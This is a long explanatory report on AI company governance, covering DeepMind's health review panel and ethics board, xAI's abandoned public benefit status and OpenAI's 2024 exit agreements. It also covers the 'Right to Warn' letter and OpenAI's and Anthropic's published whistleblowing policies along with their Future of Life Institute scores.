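DeepMind's health panel lasted much longer and did substantial work. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, set up a health division in February 2016 under co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. Streams needed confidential records from the NHS, Britain's public health service, so Suleyman appointed outside reviewers.

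The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote in its second annual report that its members had broad access to the division's work and signed no non-disclosure agreements. They could hire experts of their choosing at DeepMind's expense. In return, DeepMind asked only that they publish a report each year.

The reviewers commissioned a security audit and a legal opinion on the use of patient data, and DeepMind began fixing the minor weaknesses the audit found. The reviewers also urged the company to publish its contracts with hospitals, and it put several on its website. DeepMind agreed to let them judge it every year against 12 principles, one of which was that any employee should be able to raise concerns about risks or unethical behavior without fear of the consequences. DeepMind told the reviewers that staff could go to a manager, raise the matter at a weekly risk meeting, or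 speak in confidence to the information governance manager.

The panel had no way to force DeepMind to do anything. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for The Economist's 1843 magazine, reports that one reviewer, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. Several people told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its members' freedom to speak openly made the panel "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected.

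Huppert had a point about information, since few directors of any company can publish what they learn. But Bracken's complaint was about enforcement, and the terms support it. DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new reviewers, and Suleyman ran both DeepMind's applied work and the division they reviewed.

In June 2018 the panel noted that much of its attention went to promises that exceeded DeepMind's legal duties, and asked, "could this all be ended?" It said that Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind, might order a change, or a new chief executive might make one. The panel recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its promises survive such decisions. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, replied for the company that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

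Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They did not mention the panel. A person close to the situation told the press that it would be wound up, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. The explanation was that the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity", and the division was about to become part of something global. Because the division they reviewed was going, nobody had to dismiss the reviewers or reject their findings.

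DeepMind's hospital partners got three days' notice of the move to Google, but DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move without the hospital's consent. A hospital could therefore refuse, while the panel could only object. Suleyman had also promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google's accounts, products or services. Hodson thought this promise seemed to have been broken. DeepMind answered that making Streams a Google service did not mean Google could use the data in its other products.

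### The board that was to control AGI

DeepMind's founders had wanted protection from Google since before the sale. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to make sure the technology was not abused. The companies had not announced the board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board.

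Three years after the sale, DeepMind still would not say who sat on the board or what it discussed. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said in January 2016 that the board had convened, that its business was confidential and that it had so far served mainly to educate its members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the slow pace, arguing that the board was meant for long-term questions and that doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly.

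Hodson's sources described a much stronger body. One, who was familiar with the transaction, said Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement would put the core technology under the ethics board's control if DeepMind ever built AGI. Another source said all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

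If this is accurate, the ethics board had far more power on paper than the health panel or the 2019 council, and Google could not simply cancel that power because it came from a contract. But a board that included all three founders was better suited to protecting DeepMind from Google than to protecting the public from the company. Outsiders also could not tell whether anyone was following the agreement, because both the agreement and the board's membership were secret.

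DeepMind's managers evidently didn't think the agreement was enough, because they spent years negotiating for more. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), they wanted an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, like those non-profit groups use, because they feared leaving such powerful technology to a single company. Google ended the talks. Fudzilla could only presume that Google wanted to keep control, which is plausible, and understandable for an owner that had been covering DeepMind's losses. Hodson put those losses at £282 million in 2017 alone.

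DeepMind had some leverage. Hodson thought that many employees were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and that Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of leverage to bring back Sam Altman. DeepMind's leverage may have discouraged Google from interfering, but it did not secure legal independence.

It is unclear whether the ethics board's agreement still binds Google. The board was supposed to control AGI, so the question became more pressing when Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that he felt AGI was "close at hand" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

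### xAI drops its public benefit status

Musk started xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, committed to having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an outsider to assess its compliance every year and xAI to publish a report on its public impact, The Decoder reported. As at other public benefit corporations, the public had no vote and no say in whether the company kept that status.

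xAI gave up the status on May 9, 2024. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cited state records, this happened while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI.

The filing that ended xAI's status as a public benefit corporation was on record in Nevada, but the company doesn't seem to have announced the change. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen that status. Musk's lawyer did the same in court papers against OpenAI, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology eventually found the filings and accused xAI of using the status for publicity before abandoning it. xAI did not respond to questions about the change.

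xAI never published an impact report either. That sounds damning, but it held the status for so short a time that perhaps only one report ever fell due. Losing the status may not have changed a single decision, given how little it demands of directors. The secrecy is harder to excuse. People who trusted xAI more because it was a benefit corporation went on doing so for a year after it had stopped being one.

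### Who controls the votes now

xAI has since become part of SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive and holds most of the votes. At Alphabet, the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, which he runs. The founders' shares at Alphabet and Meta carry ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares carry one. With ten votes a share, a founder who owns just over 9% of the voting stock can outvote everybody else combined.

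Anthropic's founders have a similar majority, but they cannot use it to choose most of the directors. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no trust or non-profit parent that can appoint directors. If Meta's directors wanted to hold back a model and Zuckerberg did not, he could replace them. Meta's Oversight Board, which is made up of outsiders, can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts but has no authority over the release of AI models.

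DeepMind, now called Google DeepMind, has moved closer to Google's management. In August 2026 Hassabis became its chairman and handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Its safety framework sets rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities, but Google writes the rules and decides whether a model has met them.

Later that month, news broke that Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some staff feared the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* added a fear that it would lose access.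 The move has some merit, because people who check models for danger arguably shouldn't work for the people who build them. But the team's new colleagues defend Google's interests in public, and the team can't do much checking if it finds out about a model late or from a distance.

A body that management can dissolve constrains management only for as long as management agrees to it. The cases at Google and xAI support this, but they don't show that either company abolished a body to avoid a particular decision. They also don't show that such bodies are useless, since DeepMind's health reviewers got contracts published and security flaws fixed while they were in place.

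### What a stock listing adds

One could argue that a large listed company doesn't need a special ethics body because it already answers to investors. It must disclose important risks to them, they can sue if it misleads them, and its founders can't use their votes to exempt it from securities law. These rules would have made a real difference at xAI. A listed company must disclose changes to its charter, so SpaceX could hardly drop a public benefit status today without anyone noticing.

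The reply works less well for Google, whose shares were publicly traded throughout DeepMind's troubles. Being publicly traded did not lead it to name the ethics board's members or keep the health panel. Securities law is concerned with what matters to investors, and a panel that cost little and earned nothing probably didn't. Shareholder suits have a similar limit. They are a reasonable remedy if a company hides a dangerous flaw and its share price collapses, but they offer little if the danger falls on people who own no shares.

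Investors may object to caution that costs them money. Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026 after 27 years, suggested that his new company, Discovery Loop, would have more freedom to accept such costs. He told The New York Times that it might not always put its own finances first, Axios reported. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, and Google will be one of its investors.

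## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 call for a right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and threatened their equity if they refused. By contrast, DeepMind's health reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreements, so they could say publicly what they thought of the company.

### What departing employees had to sign

Many OpenAI employees earn more from equity, which vests in stages, than from their base salary. The papers they signed on joining allowed OpenAI to cancel even vested equity if they left and did not sign a "general release" within 60 days. Few of them thought about this condition, and staff tend to assume that vested equity is theirs, like wages already paid.

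In a release, a worker usually gives up the right to sue over past events. OpenAI's release also barred former employees from ever criticizing the company or admitting that the agreement existed, as Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. In exchange for signing, they kept equity they had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published soon afterwards, quotes a clause making anyone who broke these promises liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

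Vox obtained documents and emails showing how OpenAI got departing employees to sign exit agreements. In two cases, the company gave them seven days to sign. When one person asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

Another former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat. If he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, which are sales that a private company arranges so its shareholders can cash out. OpenAI's staff had no other practical way to sell their shares. The company could therefore leave a critic unable to sell while truthfully saying that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

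### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned two years later, after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". According to TIME, he had about $2 million in equity at stake. He estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

If he signed, he would keep his $2 million in equity but could never publicly criticize OpenAI again. If he refused, he stood to lose the equity but could give his opinion of the company and criticize it using public information. He still could not reveal what he had seen inside OpenAI, because he remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

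Kokotajlo refused to sign, which left him free to discuss the exit terms. He confirmed publicly that refusing had meant giving up a large sum. He seems to have kept his equity in the end, because OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's.

Most departing employees probably signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimates that over 500 people may have, though its first list included several who turned out not to have signed. The post focused on former staff who had moved into AI policy and safety testing, since it is hard to trust an evaluator who is not allowed to criticize one of the companies being evaluated. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, thought the post interpreted one clause too broadly. He thought the ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships was meant to stop people from stealing its business contacts.

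A former employee who later joined METR had signed the exit agreement, but recalled that the risk of financial penalties never affected any decision. This person thought confidentiality agreements did more to discourage criticism, as did the informal power of AI companies, which can make life harder for a critic's former colleagues. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that removing the non-disparagement clause would not be enough to get people to speak out.

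### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

Piper's article appeared on May 17, 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not if people refused to sign. The next day Altman apologized for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

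On May 22, Vox published documents that made these statements harder to believe. Kwon had signed a letter plainly telling departing employees that they had to sign the release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Those documents let OpenAI wipe out the equity of anyone it dismissed and decide who could sell. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge.

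Altman may have been telling the truth, since a chief executive can sign a document without reading every page. But the terms were unusual enough that one would expect a lawyer to have pointed them out to him. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Kwon's position is weaker because the letter he signed stated the threat openly.

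Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in an April 2025 court declaration for Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements (Fortune, 2025). Markov worked for Anthropic by then, and the jury's verdict did not settle whether his claim was true.

### How former staff were released

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that the company would also stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms, except in mutual agreements, where each side had promised not to criticize the other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

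The messages varied. OpenAI told some people that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and told others that it was releasing them from particular clauses. One person who worked there in 2017 noticed that the release did not lift the ban on mentioning the agreement, and asked for permission before telling anyone. The former employee at METR pointed out that only a document signed by both parties could change the original agreement, so it was unclear whether an email had any legal force.

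OpenAI's May promises also did not cover tender offers. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), former employees could sell only $2 million of equity in at least two earlier sales, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI fixed most of the problem in June. It gave both groups the same limit, stopped excluding people who worked for competitors, and promised not to force anyone to sell their equity back. Current employees would still go first if a sale attracted too many sellers. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reported that roughly 400 current and former employees were due to sell up to $10 million of shares each to the Japanese investor SoftBank that December.

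### Why OpenAI changed the terms

OpenAI's documents had included the threat to vested equity for about five years, and the company withdrew it within six days of Piper's article. The timing strongly suggests that press exposure caused the change.

Kwon's account is the best evidence for another cause. If his team caught the provision a month earlier, somebody inside OpenAI was dealing with it before the article appeared. But departing employees had not yet benefited. Lightcap signed exit papers with similar terms as late as April 29, and OpenAI was still holding them to the seven-day deadline that spring. It is not publicly known who caught the problem or how.

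Current employees also pressured the company, but according to Bloomberg, they raised concerns after the Vox report. Many had not known about the terms because those who had signed could not tell them.

No public evidence shows that anyone reported the agreements through the hotline the board had announced that March, or that the directors ordered the change, although either could have happened in private. On the available evidence, OpenAI backed down because former employees gave documents to a journalist. The rules on share sales changed in much the same way. CNBC reported on the restrictions in June, and OpenAI relaxed them by the end of the month.

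### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter made public in July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC, the federal securities regulator, to investigate the agreements. They relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. The rule also applies to companies that are not listed on a stock exchange.

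According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the whistleblowers' lawyer alleged that OpenAI had prohibited employees from telling the SEC about violations and made them give up any right to a reward. Whistleblower Network News reported that the non-disparagement clauses contained no exemption for reports to the SEC. An employee who followed the contract as written would therefore not have reported to the SEC, which is the only way to gain protection under the Dodd-Frank Act.

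The SEC has punished companies for less than the OpenAI whistleblowers alleged. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker that month over separation agreements that let former staff take part in SEC investigations and only barred them from collecting reward money.

Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint and wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" (Grassley, 2024). But the SEC does not appear to have announced any case against OpenAI over the agreements, and whether they broke the rule remains undecided. The SEC generally keeps its inquiries confidential, so it may have investigated and found too little to act on, or decided that OpenAI had already fixed the problem.

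### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Hilton. The four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

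The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees could provide this information, but under their confidentiality agreements they could raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The signers thought whistleblower law was inadequate because many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough, a description that fits both OpenAI's non-profit board and Anthropic's trust.

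They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
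4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the first principle by releasing former staff from non-disparagement terms, and it later published a policy on raising concerns. But two years later, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) were still arguing for a federal law to protect warnings about dangers that don't break the law. Several proposals in Congress would provide that protection.

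### Trade secrets and security

A mistaken employee is more likely to reveal valuable secrets when the warning goes to the public. Published details might also show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards, and nobody can take them back.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information. He defines trade secrets as information about how a system works that another organization could use to replicate it. Confidential information can be anything the company has not made public. For example, if managers say openly at work that they don't care whether their AI makes fair decisions, an employee could repeat this outside without helping anyone build a rival system. The letter's third principle would protect that employee, but not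 one who published a system's design.

The fourth principle is more controversial because it can also cover trade secrets. Saunders thinks a company should not punish an employee who reports a concern anonymously, hears nothing within the 30 days that company policy allows, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. He would not defend an employee who ignored a working process and posted intellectual property on Twitter.

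These examples are easy to judge because the company either ignores the report or never receives it. More likely, the company replies on day 29 that it has looked into the matter and disagrees. The employee may then think the process has failed while the company thinks it has worked, and the letter does not specify who decides. Protecting trade secrets also does not fully address the security concern, because a description of a weakness in a model's safeguards might be very useful to a criminal even if it is useless to a competitor.

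The second principle is the signers' better answer to security concerns, because an independent organization could examine the details in confidence. As Saunders suggests, it could tell the public only that it had received several reports and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. But the signers also wanted employees to remain free to go public until such a process existed, which gave companies worried about public disclosure a reason to set one up.

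### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in an online discussion in the summer of 2024. He wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had been removing them since June 1, two weeks after Piper's article, because it had recognized that their routine use conflicted with its mission, he said. He added that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

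McCandlish also wrote that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden any mention of the agreement. Anthropic then said it was not claiming it had never offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and it released that person from the whole agreement, including for criticism unrelated to safety.

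Anthropic's terms put much less pressure on people than OpenAI's. Severance is extra pay, often a few weeks' or months' salary, so a person who refused to sign gave up that pay but kept the equity they had earned. One participant in the discussion, who had founded a start-up, found both the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause in standard templates from lawyers and investors, and Anthropic may have copied them. But the secrecy clause still kept outsiders from knowing which former employees had agreed not to criticize the company, and Anthropic explained its practice publicly only after outsiders had started asking about it.

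## The reporting policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, five months after it began releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic published its own in December 2025, and both companies revised their policies in early 2026. OpenAI accepts a wider range of concerns than Anthropic but does not promise to formally investigate most concerns about safety. Anthropic promises to investigate concerns and tell its board about them, but only if they involve possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

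AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is a little generous, because California's SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, was about to take effect, and AIWI itself had been campaigning for publication since July. Still, SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their policies, so Anthropic did more than it had to.

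### What employees can report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It covers two kinds of reports. "Misconduct" means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. In both cases, the person reporting needs a reasonable belief but does not have to be right.

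Under OpenAI's policy, staff can report safety concerns that don't involve a broken rule, such as weak safeguards against misuse or new risks from a model's capabilities. This scope is a strength because American whistleblower statutes mostly don't cover dangers that are legal.

Anthropic's published policy is much narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the RSP. Staff with other complaints, such as fraud, have to use unpublished policies. AIWI notes that Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but that research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it. That would be valuable, since an evaluator may be among the first to notice that a company has left something out.

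The narrow scope became more of a problem in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the RSP. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies heavily on published roadmaps, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. An RSP with fewer firm duties leaves fewer breaches to report. Bullock and Arnold had the same worry about California's draft rules.

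Some dangers may fall outside the RSP. Its capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and the automation of research. Anthropic covers hacking ability in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. An engineer who discovered that colleagues had skipped a hacking test might therefore have no RSP breach to report. Anthropic presumably has a channel for such cases, because SB 53 requires one, but its public description of the anonymous channel mentions only the RSP. Anthropic also has a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an emergency system for incidents in which someone may be using its services to do harm.

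### A skipped test at OpenAI

Suppose that a week before a launch, an OpenAI engineer finds that the results of a required test for biological-weapons risk are missing. OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety worries through normal channels first, so the engineer asks the team's manager. The manager replies that an earlier version of the model passed and that there is no time to repeat the test. Unsatisfied, the engineer reports the matter anonymously through OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line.

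OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify the engineer, and that its staff can ask further questions through the hotline without learning who is answering. This protects the engineer's name well enough, but it offers less protection if only five people knew the results were missing, because the manager could probably guess which of them made the report.

The Compliance team, which runs the hotline, then has to decide whether the report describes misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, but it also gives "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern. The skipped test could be either, depending largely on whether the manager broke the rule on purpose. The engineer is unlikely to know that, and so is the Compliance team until someone investigates.

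If the team treats the report as misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. An investigator without a conflict of interest collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether they broke a law or policy. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. The engineer should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. OpenAI may also tell the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious enough.

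If the team treats the report as a safety concern, the policy requires much less. Compliance and subject experts consider whether "the right decision makers" are acting, or have acted, on sufficient information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and it does not promise to interview anyone or to decide whether the team should have run the test. The reviewers can close the matter if they find that the right executives knew about the missing results and chose to launch anyway. They can also pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the Safety and Security Committee.

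The deadlines of two days and 30 days appear only in OpenAI's description of how it handles misconduct. For safety concerns, it promises to tell the person who raised the concern once the review has ended, but gives no deadline for the review.

Treating safety concerns more lightly is sensible in one respect, because many of them are disagreements about evidence, and researchers would be reluctant to make difficult decisions if every objection led to an investigation of their conduct. When a dispute is about judgment, reviewers can reasonably ask whether the right people had the right information. That approach is much less reasonable when a rule required a test, because the test either took place or did not. In the 2023 dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a reviewer who asked only whether a suitably senior person had made the decision might have stopped at Altman's reported statement that no safety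 review was needed.

The engineer could improve the odds of an investigation by mentioning the law. OpenAI counts a violation of law as misconduct even if it was unintentional, and under SB 53 the company can face penalties for failing to follow its Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI promised the test in that document, the engineer is reporting a possible violation of law and has a strong case. Most engineers will not know this, which is one reason to get legal advice before reporting, as AIWI recommends.

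Neither kind of report delays the launch by itself. OpenAI could meet every deadline for handling misconduct reports and still release the model three weeks before the engineer received a substantive response. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the policy gives the engineer no way to report to it directly, so someone else would have to decide that the concern was worth raising with the committee.

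### The same report at Anthropic

If an engineer at Anthropic makes the same discovery and mentions it to a manager over lunch, that informal talk does not count as a report under the company's policy. The manager may well deal with the problem, but the company's promises to investigate and keep a record do not yet apply. Opening a file after every conversation would be impractical, and people ask questions more freely when they know they are not accusing anyone. But staff need to know the rule, or they may wait weeks for an investigation that nobody has started.

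The engineer then files a report, anonymously if they choose, through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting software. By default, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP. In December 2025, this was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder.

Under the RSP, the officer who receives this report also approves decisions to develop or release models and decides how to interpret the policy. If the officer approved the launch without the test, the engineer's complaint goes to the person who made the decision. The officer could also conclude that the RSP never required the test, so there was no breach.

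Anthropic has provided some ways for staff to report concerns without going through the officer. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. But the engineer may not know whether the officer approved the launch, and so may not realize that the report concerns the officer.

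The board member may not be much of an outsider either. When AIWI described the policy in December 2025, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She is also a director, so this would still satisfy the rule, but she is the chief executive's sister and, like Kaplan, one of the founders. That doesn't mean they would suppress a report, and they have staked a good deal of their reputation on the RSP. Still, an engineer who thinks the founders are rushing a launch would probably prefer to tell a director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the RSP does not guarantee.

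Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, take corrective action if a complaint is substantiated, and document its findings, but it does not commit to a date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic's policy zero out of ten both for acknowledging reports within a week and for giving feedback within three months.

Anthropic's clearest advantage is that its directors receive a quarterly update on reports of possible noncompliance, whether or not the company substantiated them. The company must also notify the board promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. At OpenAI, a report reaches the directors only if somebody decides it deserves their attention. An Anthropic officer who wrongly rejected the engineer's complaint would still have to account for it, and a suspicious director could ask to see the file.

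A quarterly update could still come two months after the launch, and it might not reach the trustees. Anthropic promises to brief them regularly on model training, test results and safeguards, but does not mention staff reports. The trustees could learn about the skipped test by asking or from a director they elected.

### Taking the concern outside

OpenAI tells its staff that they are always free to report concerns to an outside authority without informing the company first, and it promises not to punish them for doing so in good faith. The authorities it names include the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. This is a large change from OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, which discouraged such reports, according to an anonymous complaint to the SEC.

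OpenAI lists "media leaks" of confidential information as an example of misconduct, so a colleague could use the same hotline to report the engineer for giving such information to a journalist. The main policy makes no exception for someone who has tried every other route. An appendix for the European Union says that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure to act on an earlier report. An OpenAI employee in Europe may therefore have a protection that a colleague in San Francisco working on the same model lacks.

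In their fourth principle, the "Right to Warn" signers asked for something close to the European rule. OpenAI has accepted that rule where the law requires it but has not extended it to everyone else.

Anthropic's position on criticism is clearer than its position on leaks. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. An engineer could therefore say in public that Anthropic was careless about testing, but the promise does not permit the engineer to publish the test records. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's policy no points for protecting responsible disclosure to the media.

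Both companies forbid retaliation. OpenAI's definition is fairly broad and includes subtle treatment such as deliberately isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion of this kind is necessary because an employee who has made a report can also be bad at the job. However, a resentful manager could use it to punish the employee through a poor performance review, and OpenAI would then have to work out whether the review was honest. The company says it may check on people 30 to 45 days after certain investigations close, including those into retaliation, but an annual review could easily come later.

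### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

AIWI had studied OpenAI's original three-page policy with the help of lawyers and scholars, and sent the company 13 recommendations. In January 2026, AIWI found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the new policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. OpenAI said that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to AIWI.

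The details are less favorable to OpenAI than the count of improvements suggests. AIWI credits OpenAI with giving its Compliance team a central role, but says this only partly resolves its concern about the influence of company lawyers. It also says the new category of safety concerns makes the policy's scope clearer but leaves some confusion. The third critical improvement, the set of deadlines, does not clearly apply to safety concerns. On a strict reading, OpenAI has not fully made any of the three improvements for the engineer with the missing test.

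AIWI also listed four things that SB 53 requires and that OpenAI does not promise in the policy:

- monthly updates to the person who made the report
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- a yearly notice telling employees about their rights under the law
- a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders

OpenAI may do all of these in practice, but an employee deciding whether to accuse an executive can rely only on the policy, and would not learn from it that such an accusation gets special handling.

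Other gaps have less to do with California. Employees cannot appeal the outcome of a report. Outside the EU, OpenAI does not say it needs a person's consent before sharing information about their identity. It also does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps communications with lawyers out of court. If it did, an engineer who sued over retaliation might be unable to get the records of how OpenAI handled the report. AIWI found nothing that makes OpenAI's promises legally binding beyond what statutes already require. AIWI thinks well-informed employees might avoid the channel for these reasons, especially if their report concerned senior leaders or catastrophic risks.

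That last gap probably matters most, because nearly everything OpenAI has added since 2024 is a promise about its own conduct, and an employee may have no remedy if the company breaks it. Anthropic's policy raises a similar question because it describes internal reports about the RSP as legally protected from retaliation, and AIWI could not immediately tell which law the company meant.

### How Google scored highest without publishing a policy

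The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, which rates AI companies, included scores for the quality of their whistleblowing policies as of November. Google came first with 4.9 out of 10, just ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, though Google had not published its policy.

The institute scored 29 items from 0 to 10, giving zero when no information was available. It took most of them from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some about AI, such as whether a company protects people who report that it deceived outside evaluators. A company's overall score is the average of its scores for five groups of items.

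Companies could supply information by answering a survey, and Google scored well because of its answers. The institute rated the transparency of a policy separately, so keeping its policy secret barely lowered Google's quality score. Google lost points on one item, scoring 2 for how easily people can get hold of the policy. According to its survey answers, Google protects former employees, suppliers and research partners as well as current staff, and covers misleading statements about what its AI can do. OpenAI's answers were narrower on both points. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies tell the truth.

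It updated the scores in the July 2026 edition, using evidence gathered up to June 3:

| Company | November 2025 | June 2026 | What the 2026 score relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Survey answers and a public harassment policy |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |
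| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | Brief public statement |
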